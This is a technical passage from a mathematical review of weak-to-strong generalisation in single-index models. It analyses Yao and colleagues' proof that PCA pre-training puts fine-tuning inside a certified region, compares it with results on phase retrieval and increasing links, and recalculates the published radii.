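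Their main experiment fixed λ at 15, varied ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and fine-tuned for only 30 steps. The student ended closer to the target than its supervisor only when ρ exceeded a critical value. The student's final distance from the target changes smoothly with ρ, and the critical value is where it equals the supervisor's distance, so it is not a sharp transition like the detection threshold. With such a strong spike, β is 0.999 and the starting overlap is almost exactly ρ. Any start with ρ above about 0.5 is therefore closer to the target than the supervisor before fine-tuning begins, and a student that never moved from there would also end closer than its supervisor.

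Fine-tuning also contributes, though. In a separate experiment on learning rates, a student with ρ = 0.4 started further from the target than its supervisor but ended closer at suitable learning rates.

Distance from the target is also an imperfect measure of success here, because Yao and colleagues define weak-to-strong generalisation by the population loss, and the two measures can disagree on spiked inputs. For example, when λ = 15, ρ = 0.6 and the supervisor's error is unrelated to the spike, a student that starts exactly on the spike is 53 degrees from the target, while the supervisor is 60 degrees away. But for the cubic link, the student's loss is about 14 times the supervisor's, because the inputs vary so much along the spike that the student's predictions are far too large. Fine-tuning has to correct this before the student is better than the supervisor by their definition.

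### How many labels a PCA start saves

Jones-McCormick and colleagues prove the main positive result for training on correct labels. They call a start effective if training from it brings the overlap with the target to 1 as the dimension grows. They prove that PCA gives an effective start if the spike lies in a region around the target where the average gradient pushes **w** toward the target, and if the numbers of labelled and unlabelled samples per dimension grow without bound, however slowly. The region has a fixed size that depends on the link function, λ and ρ.

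A random start needs at least order *d*² labelled samples under their conditions, so pre-training reduces the number of labels needed by almost a factor of *d*. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, the requirement drops from 100 million labels to somewhat more than 10,000. The theorem doesn't cover the setting of Yao and colleagues, who hold the number of labels per dimension fixed and accept some remaining error.

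Jones-McCormick and colleagues compared a random start with a PCA start in a 1,000-dimensional simulation, using the cubic link with λ = 1, ρ = 0.45 and 1.5 million labelled examples. They chose these settings so that a random start would probably have succeeded if the inputs had no spike. With the spike, the random start made little or no progress, while the PCA start reached the target, even though the spike is 63 degrees from the target. When they lowered ρ far enough, the PCA start failed too.

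They also trained from two hand-picked starts that had the same overlap of 0.25 with the target, with very different results. In the first start, **w** had a large positive component along the spike, and in the second this component was negative. The average gradient explains the difference. As in the earlier failure theorem, training first shrinks this component towards zero, because large predictions increase the loss. This removes some of the overlap with the target when the component is positive and adds some when it is negative. A calculation for these settings confirms that the first start initially loses overlap and the second gains it.

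The PCA start is a better starting point than either. When **w** is exactly on the spike, the push away from it has no preferred direction, so the labels' pull towards the target determines which way **w** moves. Whether training succeeds on spiked inputs therefore depends on more than the overlap with the target.

### Where the saving is exponential, and where there is none

Pre-training reduces the need for labels most when the spike and the target coincide. Jones-McCormick and colleagues point out that, in this case, training from a random start with small enough steps stays trapped near zero overlap even with exponentially many labels. PCA solves the same problem with slightly more than order *d* unlabelled samples and needs labels only to determine the sign. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because developers who knew that the spike was the target would have no reason to fine-tune.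 It also concerns a weakness of one training rule on one loss.

Pre-training doesn't help if the spike is undetectable or perpendicular to the target. It also helps little when the link is easy to learn. Jones-McCormick and colleagues show this for transfer learning, a related setting where the inputs have no spike and training starts from a direction learned from labels on a related task. There, a fixed starting overlap doesn't change the order of the sample count for *k* = 1 and reduces it by only a logarithmic factor for *k* = 2. For *k* ≥ 3, it reduces the sample count by a power of *d*.

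The count of the savings leaves out the labels needed to learn the related task. The two tasks share the same link function, so learning the first from a random start takes as many labels as learning the second from a random start. Transfer is therefore worthwhile only if labels for the first task are easy to get or if one learned direction serves several later tasks.

### Using the spike without pre-training

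The labelled inputs contain the same spike as the unlabelled ones, so a learner could ignore the labels, run PCA on the fine-tuning inputs, and start from the result. With λ = 3 and one labelled example per dimension, this gives an overlap of 0.82 with the spike. Separate pre-training data are essential only if the spike is too weak for PCA to detect in the fine-tuning set but strong enough to detect in a larger one. The theorems compare a PCA start with a random start, and they provide less information about the value of extra data.

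Changing the training rule can also remove the trap. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* reports a similar failure and shows that a suitable normalisation of the weights, similar to batch normalisation, can fix it. A plausible reason is that normalising **w**·**x** to a fixed variance keeps the predictions from growing as **w** turns towards the spike, so training no longer pushes **w** away from it.

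The same paper shows that with a large enough spike, the number of samples no longer depends on the information exponent. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the spike is the target and **w** has overlap *m* with it. The correlation between **w**·**x** and **v\***·**x** is then

*m*√(1 + λ) / √(1 + λ*m*²).

In 10,000 dimensions a random start has *m* = 0.01. With λ = 15, the correlation is still only 0.04. With λ = 10,000 it is 0.71, because the spike dominates the inputs and projections onto almost any direction follow the target. The flat region around a random start then disappears. In the models of Yao and colleagues and Jones-McCormick and colleagues, λ stays fixed as *d* grows, so the spike cannot remove the flat region in this way.

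### PCA as a stand-in for next-token training

During pre-training, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Yao and colleagues substitute PCA for this process and defend the choice by citing results that some other learning methods reduce to PCA in certain regimes. The main examples are autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. This is reasonable evidence that PCA is more than a mathematical convenience, but predicting the next token is a different task from reproducing an input. An autoencoder has to capture the directions with the most variance, whatever they mean, while a language model has to capture whatever helps prediction, including directions with very little variance.

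Modeling pre-training as PCA could therefore underestimate what pre-training learns. A concept such as whether a sentence is negated may account for little of the variation in text but still matter a lot for predicting the next word. PCA would miss it if λ were below the threshold, while next-token training might learn it well.

It could also be too optimistic, because a direction can have high variance without being relevant. The title of one paper that Yao and colleagues cite on the dominant directions in language models' activations describes them as "rogue dimensions" that "obscure representational quality". If the dominant direction is an artefact of this kind, λ is large and ρ is close to zero, as in the bottom row of the table.

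More fundamentally, the theoretical model treats the spike as a property of the data that pre-training only has to find, whereas pre-training a language model creates the structure of the activations that its final layers receive. Longer pre-training in the theoretical model increases α, which improves β and leaves ρ unchanged. In a real network, it may change all three, and an improvement in ρ could easily matter most. Also, when developers add a new output layer to a pre-trained network and train it, that layer usually starts from random or zero weights rather than along the direction in which the activations vary most, so the benefit of pre-training in that case is better features.

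The Gaussian assumption seems less of a problem, at least for the benefit of a good start. Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, replace it with the condition that the loss keeps sloping towards the target outside a thin band around the equator. Under this condition, training from an overlap of one half needs only order *d* samples, whatever the information exponent. They show that inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction can meet the condition without being Gaussian. For inputs that lack this symmetry but are close to Gaussian, their guarantee covers only exponents up to 2, so it excludes the hard links for which Yao and colleagues invoke pre-training.

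Yao and colleagues acknowledge that PCA may not capture the non-linear feature learning of large networks. Their argument would also hold for any other pre-training that gives a starting **w** inside the certified region.

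## Why training that starts close enough is pulled in and stays in

Starting inside the certified region helps only if training then moves **w** towards the target and keeps it in the region. Yao and colleagues prove both for one-pass training in high dimensions. They show that the average gradient pulls **w** towards **v\***, calculate how much of that pull is lost by rescaling **w** to length 1 after each step, and show that the randomness of single examples is too weak to cancel the remaining pull.

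The argument follows a standard plan for non-convex losses, which *Lecture notes on non-convex algorithms for low-rank matrix recovery* (2021) describes in two parts. The first is to show that some neighbourhood of the solution contains no bad critical points, which are points where the gradient vanishes but which are not solutions. The second is to show that every step of the method stays in that neighbourhood. An arbitrary starting point is not guaranteed to lie there, so the start must be chosen carefully. In high dimensions, the neighbourhood must also not shrink as *d* grows.

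### Curvature at the target

At the target, the learner predicts every correct label exactly and the loss is zero. Suppose **w** moves a small distance ε away from **v\*** in the direction of a unit vector **u**. Its prediction on an input **x** changes by about ε·*f* ′(*z*)·(**u**·**x**), so the loss rises to about

½ε² · E[*f* ′(*z*)² (**u**·**x**)²],

where E stands for the average over inputs. This average is the curvature of the loss in the direction **u**. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, collects the curvatures in all directions, and its smallest eigenvalue is the curvature in the flattest direction.

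Without a spike, the curvature is easy to work out. If **u** is perpendicular to **v\***, then **u**·**x** is independent of *z* and has variance 1, so the curvature is E[*f* ′²]. If **u** points along **v\***, then **u**·**x** is *z* itself and the curvature is E[*f* ′²*z*²]. Every other direction gives a weighted average of these two numbers. With a spike, *z* has variance σ² = 1 + λρ², and the extra variance of the inputs can only help. Yao and colleagues conclude that the smallest eigenvalue at the target is at least

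μ₀ = min( E[*f* ′(*z*)²], E[*f* ′(*z*)² *z*²/σ²] ).

They assume that μ₀ is positive, but this is hardly an assumption, because it holds for every smooth link function that is not constant.

For the cubic link scaled to variance 1, and inputs without a spike, the two averages are 3 and 15. The first equals the second derivative of the loss 1 − cos³θ at θ = 0. More generally, E[*f* ′²] is at least *k* for any link with variance 1 and information exponent *k*. The loss for a hard link, one with large *k*, therefore curves sharply around the target even though it is nearly flat around the equator.

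Since **w** stays on the sphere, any small move away from the target is perpendicular to **v\***. So without a spike, only E[*f* ′²] matters for training, and taking the minimum is a precaution. Taking it lowers μ₀ from 0.043 to 0.029 in one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a hyperbolic tangent with its linear part removed.

### How far the curvature extends

Away from the target the learner makes errors, and these add a second term to the Hessian. The curvature in the direction **u** is now the average of

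[ *f* ′(**w**·**x**)² + (*f*(**w**·**x**) − *f*(**v\***·**x**)) · *f* ″(**w**·**x**) ] · (**u**·**x**)².

The squared derivative is never negative, but the term with the error can be, and far from the target it may outweigh the rest. How soon this can happen depends on *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃, the largest absolute values of the first three derivatives of *f*. Write *q* = (**w** − **v\***)·**x** for the gap between the two projections. The expression in square brackets then differs from its value at the target by at most

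3*M*₁*M*₂|*q*| + ½*M*₁*M*₃*q*².

If **w** is at distance *r* from the target, *q* has a standard deviation of at most *r*√(1 + λ), however many coordinates **x** has. The dimension drops out at this point. The curvature depends on an input only through its projections onto **w**, **v\*** and **u**, and no projection onto a unit vector has a variance above 1 + λ. Averaging over inputs, Yao and colleagues find that the curvature at distance *r* is lower than at the target by at most

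*C*₁*r* + *C*₂*r*², where *C*₁ = 3√3·*M*₁*M*₂(1 + λ)^(3/2) and *C*₂ = 1.5·*M*₁*M*₃(1 + λ)².

They allow the curvature to fall by half, to μ = μ₀/2. The radius at which it could fall that far is the positive solution of *C*₁ζ + *C*₂ζ² = μ₀/2, which is

ζ\* = (−*C*₁ + √(*C*₁² + 2*C*₂μ₀)) / (2*C*₂).

Nothing in this formula contains *d*.

Curvature becomes a pull in one more step. Along the straight line from **v\*** to **w**, the slope of the loss *L* starts at zero and rises at a rate of at least μ, so at distance *r*

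∇*L*(**w**)·(**w** − **v\***) ≥ μ*r*².

If the left side is positive, the average step points towards **v\***. Optimisation theorists call this kind of inequality one-point convexity. If a flawed supervisor provides the labels, the average gradient can be off by up to the label bias φ, and the right side drops to μ*r*² − φ*r*. The average step is then guaranteed to point towards **v\*** only when the distance *r* is greater than φ/μ.

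Yao and colleagues could have proved a larger radius without extra assumptions. The inequality only requires the average curvature along the line to be at least μ, but they require the curvature to be at least μ at every point, including the far end. Using the average would increase ζ\* by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

The argument does not depend on the information exponent. The first example is a link with exponent 1, a smoothed version of ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Both easy and hard links have a region of fixed size around the target in which the average gradient pulls inwards. This agrees with the earlier result of Ben Arous and colleagues that the descent phase takes order *d* samples for any link.

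### What rescaling takes away

One-point convexity describes a vector that can move freely in space, but rescaling undoes any change in the length of **w**, and some of the pull may have come from such a change. The vector **w** − **v\*** has a small component along **w**, equal to 1 − *m* = *r*²/2. If the gradient also has a component along **w**, the product of the two is part of the pull, and rescaling removes it.

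To keep track of this, write Δ = *r*² for the squared distance to the target, η for the step size and **g** for the gradient on one example. Yao and colleagues show that, barring exceptionally large inputs, one step followed by rescaling gives

Δ(new) ≤ Δ − 2η·**g**·(**w** − **v\***) + ηΔ·(**w**·**g**) + 7η²‖**g**‖².

Here 2η·**g**·(**w** − **v\***) is the pull toward **v\*** without rescaling, and ηΔ·(**w**·**g**) is the part of that pull that rescaling removes. The term 7η²‖**g**‖² covers the loss of overlap described earlier, which comes from steps that lengthen **w**. The coefficient 7 is a loose upper bound, and in high dimensions the true value is at most about 1.

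With correct labels, the average of **w**·**g** is at most *M*₁²(1 + λ)*r* in size. The part that rescaling removes is then of order *r*³, while the pull is of order *r*², so the pull is larger close enough to the target. A flawed supervisor adds at most φ to the bound on the average.

To find out how close is enough, Yao and colleagues split the available pull, 2μΔ per unit of step size. They keep μΔ for moving **w** towards the target, set aside (μ/2)Δ to cover the effect of rescaling, and use the remaining (μ/2)Δ against label bias. The share for rescaling is sufficient if *M*₁²(1 + λ)*r* + φ is at most μ/2 everywhere in the region. The theorem separately requires φ to be at most μζ/2. Putting the two together gives

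ζ ≤ μ / (2*M*₁²(1 + λ) + μ).

This is the drift budget. The certified radius ζ is the smaller of ζ\* and the drift budget, and it still does not depend on *d*.

The drift budget limits the radius for every link function. The average of *f* ′² cannot exceed *M*₁², so μ is at most *M*₁²/2. The budget is therefore at most 1/(5 + 4λ), which is below 12 degrees even when λ is close to zero.

This cap comes from the proof, which bounds the pull and the effect of rescaling separately and takes the worst case of each, so it may not limit training itself. Without a spike, the loss falls all the way from the equator to the target, so the average step still leads towards **v\*** after rescaling from anywhere on that side, and no budget is needed. Spiked inputs call for some caution, because a large component along the spike can make **w** move away from the target at first, as in the simulation by Jones-McCormick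 and colleagues.

### Noise from single examples

The argument so far is about the average gradient, but training uses one example at a time, and a single gradient is much longer than the average. Let **s** be the supervisor's direction. The learner's error on an input is at most *M*₁·|(**w** − **s**)·**x**|, the derivative in the gradient is at most *M*₁, and the squared length of **x** is about *d*. From this, Yao and colleagues derive that the average of ‖**g**‖² is at most *Gd*, where the constant *G* is slightly above 4*M*₁⁴(1 + λ). The factor of 4 is the largest possible squared distance between two unit vectors.

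With step size η = δ/*d*, the term 7η²‖**g**‖² averages at most 7δ²*G*/*d*, and the pull left after offsetting rescaling and bias is δμΔ/*d*. Both are proportional to 1/*d*, so their ratio does not depend on *d*. If the step size shrank more slowly than 1/*d*, the noise would outweigh the pull as *d* grew, and if it shrank faster, α*d* steps would be too few to make meaningful progress.

The label bias still has to go into the accounts. It can push **w** outwards by up to 2φ*r* per unit of step size, and for any *r*

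2φ*r* ≤ (μ/2)*r*² + 2φ²/μ.

The share of the pull set aside for bias covers (μ/2)*r*², which leaves the constant 2φ²/μ. Adding everything up gives a recursion for the squared distance after *t* steps:

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − δμ/*d*)·Δₜ + (δμ/*d*)·*D*∞ + (δ/*d*)·ξₜ, where *D*∞ = 7δ*G*/μ + 2φ²/μ².

The last term, ξₜ, is random and averages zero. Without it, the bound on Δ would close a fraction δμ/*d* of its remaining gap to *D*∞ at every step. After *N* = α*d* steps, a fraction (1 − δμ/*d*)^(α*d*) of the original gap would remain, which is close to e^(−αδμ) when *d* is large. How far training gets therefore depends on α, the number of samples per dimension.

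*D*∞ is the long-run floor, the squared distance below which the proof no longer guarantees progress. Smaller steps reduce its 7δ*G*/μ term but slow training. The 2φ²/μ² term does not depend on the step size or the amount of data, because it comes from label errors that do not average out.

In this model, the noise part of the floor also comes from the supervisor. If the labels are correct, **s** is the target, and the learner's errors shrink as **w** approaches it. The average of ‖**g**‖² is then at most about *M*₁⁴(1 + λ)Δ*d*, which is proportional to Δ. This noise slows the approach but doesn't stop it. For small enough δ, the expected squared distance keeps shrinking by a constant factor for each additional sample per dimension, and there is no floor. With a flawed supervisor, the learner's outputs still differ from the labels even when **w** equals the target, so its gradients don't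 shrink to zero.

### Why the path does not leave

The argument appears circular because the recursion holds only while **w** is inside the certified region, yet the argument uses the recursion to show that **w** stays inside.

Yao and colleagues avoid this by considering the first step at which **w** leaves the region. The recursion is valid until then, and applying it repeatedly from the start shows that the squared distance is at most a weighted average of its starting value and *D*∞, plus the accumulated noise. If the starting value and *D*∞ are both below ζ² by some margin, and the accumulated noise is smaller than this margin, then the squared distance at the step where **w** supposedly leaves is still below ζ², which is a contradiction. So **w** stays in the region throughout the run.

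Whether this works depends on how much noise accumulates. Each step adds (δ/*d*)·ξₜ, where ξₜ is of order 1, so the total over α*d* steps is of order δ√α/√*d*.

Noise of order 1/√*d* can make training from a random direction fail, because the initial overlap with the target is no larger than the noise. When training starts inside the certified region, the noise must push **w** across a much wider margin to make it leave. Yao and colleagues use a fixed margin at the start and one of order *d*⁻ᶜ at the floor, with *c* below ½, so both margins exceed the noise once *d* is large enough. The probability that **w** ever leaves then falls faster than any inverse power of *d*.

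The standard tool for making this rigorous, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, requires a bound on the size of each random contribution, but Gaussian inputs are unbounded. The proof therefore uses a modified run that discards any input for which ‖**x**‖² or |(**w** − **s**)·**x**| is exceptionally large, and shows that this run is almost always identical to the real one.

The printed version of this step has a small gap. The random term ξₜ also involves the projections of **x** onto **w** and **v\***, and the two stated bounds allow these to be as large as √*d*. With projections that large, the inequality gives a noise bound that does not vanish as *d* grows. But each projection is Gaussian with variance at most 1 + λ, so it can be bounded in the same way, and the conclusion still holds.

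### The theorem and its four conditions

The full theorem of Yao and colleagues covers pre-training by PCA followed by fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels. As *d* grows with α fixed, the path stays inside the certified region with high probability, and the expected squared distance from the target after *N* steps is at most

e^(−αδμ)·ζ² + (1 − e^(−αδμ))·*D*∞,

plus a term that vanishes roughly like 1/√*d*. It requires four conditions, in which ε₀ and ε\_d are the small margins at the start and at the floor.

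| Condition | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable spike | λ > √((1 + τ²) / (α(1 − τ²))) | PCA can find the spike accurately enough |
| Task alignment | ρ ≥ (τ + ε₀)·√((αλ² + 1) / (αλ² − 1)) | Training starts inside the region |
| Informative supervisor | φ ≤ μ·√((1 − τ)/2) | Label bias adds at most ζ²/2 to the floor |
| Small steps | δ ≤ μ(1 − τ − ε\_d) / (7*G*) | Noise adds less than ζ²/2 to the floor |

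The condition on the spike is redundant because ρ cannot exceed 1, so the alignment condition already implies it. Both conditions also rely on the misprinted formula for the accuracy of PCA. With the standard formula, they reduce to one requirement, that the starting overlap ρβ exceed τ.

Together, the conditions on the supervisor and the steps keep the floor inside the region by limiting each source of error to half of the squared radius. A narrower region therefore requires a better start, more accurate labels and smaller steps. The largest permitted δ is proportional to ζ², so halving the radius quadruples the number of samples needed for the same relative progress. Even in the paper's most favourable example, closing most of the gap to the floor takes over 80,000 labelled samples per dimension.

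The bound also uses ζ², the squared distance at the edge of the region, as the starting value for every run. For a run that begins well inside the region, putting its actual starting distance into the recursion gives a tighter bound.

Yao and colleagues tested the condition on steps by varying the learning rate in a 200-dimensional simulation. With very small learning rates, the students hardly moved. Between about 0.0001 and 0.001, they all ended closer to the target than the supervisor. Above roughly 0.01, every run ended about 1.4 from the target and perpendicular to it, even those that had started very close to it. The theorem does not strictly apply to these simulations, because they use the cubic link, whose first two derivatives are unbounded, but the pattern is what we would expect from it.

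### Increasing link functions need no warm start

One-point convexity can hold over a much larger region if the link function *f* always increases, as the logistic curve does. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) proved this in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* for a classification problem in which each label is 1 with probability *f*(**θ**₀·**x**) and 0 otherwise, where **θ**₀ is the unknown true vector. The learner fits a vector **θ**, which need not have length 1, by minimising the squared difference between the labels and *f*(**θ**·**x**).

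If the length of **θ**₀ is at most *R*/3 for some known *R*, then given somewhat more than *d* log *d* samples, gradient descent converges exponentially fast from every start within 2*R*/3 of **θ**₀. The zero vector is always within that distance, so the learner can begin there without knowing anything about the direction of **θ**₀.

The reason is visible in the formula for the pull. Writing *a* = **θ**·**x** and *b* = **θ**₀·**x**, the pull towards **θ**₀ is proportional to the average of

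(*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)) · (*a* − *b*) · *f* ′(*a*).

If *f* is increasing, the first two factors always have the same sign and the third is positive, so no input pushes **w** away from the target. The cubic link *z*³ − 3*z* decreases between −1 and 1, so some inputs push **w** towards the target, others push it away, and the net effect has to be calculated.

Yao and colleagues present their result as a relaxation of this one because it requires the link's slope to be non-zero only on average, in the sense that μ₀ is positive. Neither result implies the other, though. Yao and colleagues cover many more link functions but guarantee the pull only within a few degrees of the target, while Mei and colleagues cover a ball that includes an uninformed start.

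The two results are also consistent with the failure of random starts. An increasing link has a positive average slope, so its information exponent is 1. The theorem of Mei and colleagues therefore does not cover any link for which one-pass training from a random start needs more than order *d* samples. For those links, it is natural to look for a local guarantee like that of Yao and colleagues.

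Mei and colleagues instead handle noise by using the whole data set at every step. They prove that the gradient on *n* samples is within about √(*d* log *n*/*n*) of the population gradient simultaneously at every point of the ball. When this bound holds, the rest of the argument is deterministic, and a recursion for the squared distance very similar to the one above shows that **θ** approaches **θ**₀. Averaging over the data also makes the gradient much smaller, so the step size does not need to shrink with *d*, and neither the number of steps nor the speed of convergence depends on the dimension.

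This approach would not work for Yao and colleagues because they set *n* = α*d* with α fixed, so the error √(*d* log *n*/*n*) equals √(log(α*d*)/α), which grows slowly with *d* instead of vanishing. They need to control the noise only along the path that training takes, which is possible because each example is new and therefore independent of the current **w**.

### Warm starts in phase retrieval

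Starting close to the target and then descending was a well-established approach before anyone applied it to fine-tuning. A well-known case is phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from measurements that record only the size of its projections. It arises in X-ray crystallography because detectors measure the intensity of light but not its phase. In the real-valued case, phase retrieval is a single-index model with the link *z*², whose information exponent is 2.

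*Phase Retrieval via Wirtinger Flow* (Candès, Li and Soltanolkotabi, 2014) solves it in two stages. The first averages *y*·**xx**ᵀ over the data, which gives the sample covariance matrix with each input weighted by its label *y*, and takes the top eigenvector of that matrix. The second starts from this eigenvector and runs a version of gradient descent suited to complex numbers.

The first stage resembles pre-training by PCA, except that the labels create the spike, so the inputs need no special structure. For a real signal of length 1 and standard Gaussian inputs, the weighted matrix is on average the identity plus 2**v\*v\***ᵀ, so its top eigenvector is the target. The method does not carry over directly to hard links, because the strength of the spike is the average of *f*(*z*)(*z*² − 1), which is zero whenever the information exponent is 3 or more.

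Candès and colleagues prove that with order *d* log *d* measurements, the first stage gives a point within one eighth of the signal's length of a solution, and that descent from any point within that distance converges geometrically to that solution. For unit vectors, a distance of 1/8 is an angle of about 7 degrees, close to the 6.1 degrees in Yao and colleagues' widest example.

The heart of the proof is a stronger form of one-point convexity, which they call the regularity condition. In the notation used here, it requires that

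∇*L*(**w**)·(**w** − **v\***) ≥ ‖**w** − **v\***‖²/*a* + ‖∇*L*(**w**)‖²/*b*

for some positive constants *a* and *b*. With this condition, it takes only a line or two to show that the path stays inside. A step of size *h* changes the squared distance by −2*h*·∇*L*(**w**)·(**w** − **v\***) + *h*²‖∇*L*(**w**)‖². By the regularity condition this is at most

−(2*h*/*a*)·‖**w** − **v\***‖² + *h*(*h* − 2/*b*)·‖∇*L*(**w**)‖².

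If *h* is at most 2/*b*, the term containing the gradient is not positive, so every step reduces the squared distance to the target by at least the fraction 2*h*/*a*. Since the distance only shrinks, the path cannot leave the region.

This argument is much simpler than the one for fine-tuning. The method does not rescale its vector after each step, so the argument needs no drift budget. The measurements are exact, so the gradient vanishes at the solution and there is no error floor. Candès and colleagues also note that the gradient is noisier further from the solution, so in their experiments they start with small steps and increase them over the first few hundred iterations.

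*A Deterministic Theory for Exact Non-Convex Phase Retrieval* (Yonel and Yazici, 2020) replaces the probabilistic argument with a single condition on the measurements, and derives from it how the accuracy of the start relates to the regularity condition. *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* (2017) shows that training can safely take steps of order 1/log *d*, much larger than the order 1/*d* that Candès and colleagues had to assume. Larger steps are safe because the whole path stays in a smaller region, where the remaining error is nearly perpendicular to every measurement vector and the loss behaves much better than in the rest of the neighbourhood.

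The same work finds that fast convergence doesn't require a carefully designed start, and Mei and colleagues remark that descent often succeeds from a random start in practice in problems of this type. This fits the earlier sample counts for links with an exponent of 2, where a random start needs only a factor of log *d* more samples. In phase retrieval, a warm start is therefore often more useful for proving convergence than for running the algorithm.

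## How wide the region is

The radius of the certified region does not depend on the dimension, but it is only a few degrees. Yao and colleagues calculate it for three link functions with a weak spike (λ = 0.05) and get 6.1, 0.6 and 2.7 degrees. All three calculations contain errors, and only one of the links satisfies the assumptions of their theorem. The last column of the table gives radii recalculated from the same formulas with consistent inputs, for a spike that coincides with the target. Yao and colleagues did not publish these values.

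| Link function | Information exponent | Published radius | Recalculated radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ReLU | 1 | 6.1° | 3.3° |
| tanh *z* − *cz* | 3 | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| Smoothed leaky ReLU − *cz* | 2 | 2.7° | 2.0° |

### What is wrong with the published examples

The ReLU example combines the published curvature bound for the sharp ReLU, μ₀ = 0.5, with bounds on the higher derivatives of a heavily smoothed version. The sharp ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so its second derivative has no finite bound and the formula would give no certified region. The smoothed version's slope rises gradually and is close to ½ for most inputs, so its μ₀ is only about 0.26, close to the square of ½. With this value, the radius falls to 3.3 degrees.

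This correction also raises the sample counts given earlier for the paper's most favourable example. Pre-training needs about 120,000 unlabelled samples per dimension to land inside the region, instead of 37,000. Fine-tuning needs about a million labelled samples per dimension to close most of the gap to the error floor, instead of 80,000. The example's link has exponent 1, so it is not one of the hard concepts the theorem is about.

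The leaky ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and ½ for negative ones. Yao and colleagues smooth it and subtract a multiple of *z* to make its average slope zero. The slope then lies between −¼ and ¼, so its square, and therefore μ₀, is at most 0.0625, but the published value is 0.25. The resulting function is also even, with exponent 2. Yao and colleagues rule out even links because the labels then do not determine the sign of the PCA direction.

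That leaves tanh *z* − *cz*, where *c* is the average slope of tanh *z*. Yao and colleagues give *c* as 0.380, but it is about 0.60 for inputs with variance 1.05. The published value leaves the link with an average slope of about 0.22, so its exponent is 1. Correcting *c* raises the exponent to 3, and the link then meets all the assumptions. The average of *f* ′² becomes about 0.10 and the average of *f* ′²*z*²/σ² about 0.18, so μ₀ is 0.10 instead of the published 0.029. The certified radius is ζ = 0.019, or 1.1 degrees.

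Two of the published radii are also wrong because of arithmetic errors. The published inputs give a radius of 0.3 degrees for the tanh link, about half the stated value, and 3.2 degrees for the leaky ReLU.

### What the theorem requires for the tanh link

For a radius of 1.1 degrees, the theorem requires a very small step size, at most δ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Since μ is about 0.05, shrinking the initial error term by a factor of *e* takes 1/(δμ), or roughly 8 million, labelled samples per dimension.

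In 10,000 dimensions, the theorem's bound for fine-tuning from a good start is 83 billion labelled examples, compared with a rough estimate of *d*², or 100 million, for a random start. The bound is lower than that estimate only above roughly 8 million dimensions. In lower dimensions a good start may still help a great deal, but the bound is too loose to show it. For example, the coefficient 7 in the bound on the noise could be about 1, which would reduce the threshold from 8 million dimensions to about 1.2 million.

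Pre-training also has to be extremely accurate. Even if the spike is exactly the target, PCA needs about 1.2 million unlabelled samples per dimension to get within 1.1 degrees of it, or 4.6 billion samples in 4,000 dimensions.

### Stronger spikes and smaller certified regions

A stronger spike is easier to detect, but it shrinks the certified radius because the constants *C*₁ and *C*₂, which bound how quickly the curvature can fall, grow with the spike strength λ. The table repeats the calculation for the tanh link at four spike strengths, with *c* adjusted each time to keep the exponent at 3. The spike again coincides with the target, and all sample counts are per dimension.

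| λ | Unlabelled samples to detect the spike | Certified radius | Unlabelled samples to land inside | Labelled samples to shrink the initial term by *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 1.1° | 1.2 million | 8 million |
| 1 | 1 | 0.58° | 20,000 | 23 million |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.15° | 62,000 | 1.7 billion |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.005° | 9 million | 140 trillion |

As λ increases, the number of unlabelled samples needed to land inside the region first falls, because the gain in PCA's accuracy outweighs the smaller radius, and then rises. At λ = 15 the region is so narrow that more unlabelled samples are needed than at λ = 0.05. The number of labelled samples needed rises throughout. Yao and colleagues used λ = 15 in their main simulations, where students succeeded after a few dozen steps.

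The shrinkage comes almost entirely from the proof. This is easiest to check with a cubic link, because its average loss has an exact formula. Take *z*³ − 3(1 + λ)*z*, which has exponent 3 when the spike coincides with the target. The loss then depends only on the overlap *m*, and gradient flow moves towards the target whenever

λ(5*s*⁴ − 4σ²*s*² + σ⁴) < 2σ⁶*m*,

where *s*² = 1 + λ*m*² is the variance of the learner's projection **w**·**x** and σ² = 1 + λ is the variance of **v\***·**x**. The left side comes from the size of the learner's predictions, which pushes **w** away from the spike, and the right side comes from their correlation with the labels. Solving for *m* shows that flow reaches the target from any start within 88 degrees at λ = 0.05, 86 degrees at λ = 1, 84 degrees at λ = 3 and 75 degrees at λ = 15.

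A stronger spike narrows this region only slightly. The link differs from the one in the table, so the two sets of angles are not strictly comparable, but the difference between 75 degrees and 0.005 is far too large for the choice of link to explain.

### The exact region without a spike

Spike-free inputs allow exact calculations for every Hermite link. For degree *k*, the loss 1 − *m*ᵏ becomes 1 − cosᵏθ at an angle θ from the target. Its slope is *k* cosᵏ⁻¹θ sin θ, and its curvature along the path to the target is

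*k* cosᵏ⁻²θ · (cos²θ − (*k* − 1) sin²θ).

The curvature in the θ direction is positive when tan θ is below 1/√(*k* − 1). In the other directions on the sphere, the curvature is *k* cosᵏθ, which is positive up to the equator, so the loss is convex up to an angle of arctan(1/√(*k* − 1)). For the cubic, this is 35.3 degrees.

Convexity ends where the slope is steepest, so it is a poor guide to where training stops working. For the cubic, the slope is 1.15 at 35 degrees, 0.65 at 60 degrees and 0.09 at 80 degrees, and it reaches zero only at the equator.

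A more useful measure is the relative rate at which gradient flow shrinks the squared distance to the target. This rate is *k* *m*ᵏ⁻¹(1 + *m*), which equals 2*k* at the target and falls as the overlap *m* falls. The table gives the angle at which the convex region ends and the angles at which the curvature and this rate fall to half their values at the target.

| *k* | Curvature falls by half | Loss stops being convex | Rate of approach falls by half | Exact flow reaches the target from |
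|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30° | 45° | 52° | below 90° |
| 3 | 23° | 35° | 41° | below 90° |
| 4 | 19° | 30° | 35° | below 90° |
| 10 | 12° | 18° | 22° | below 90° |

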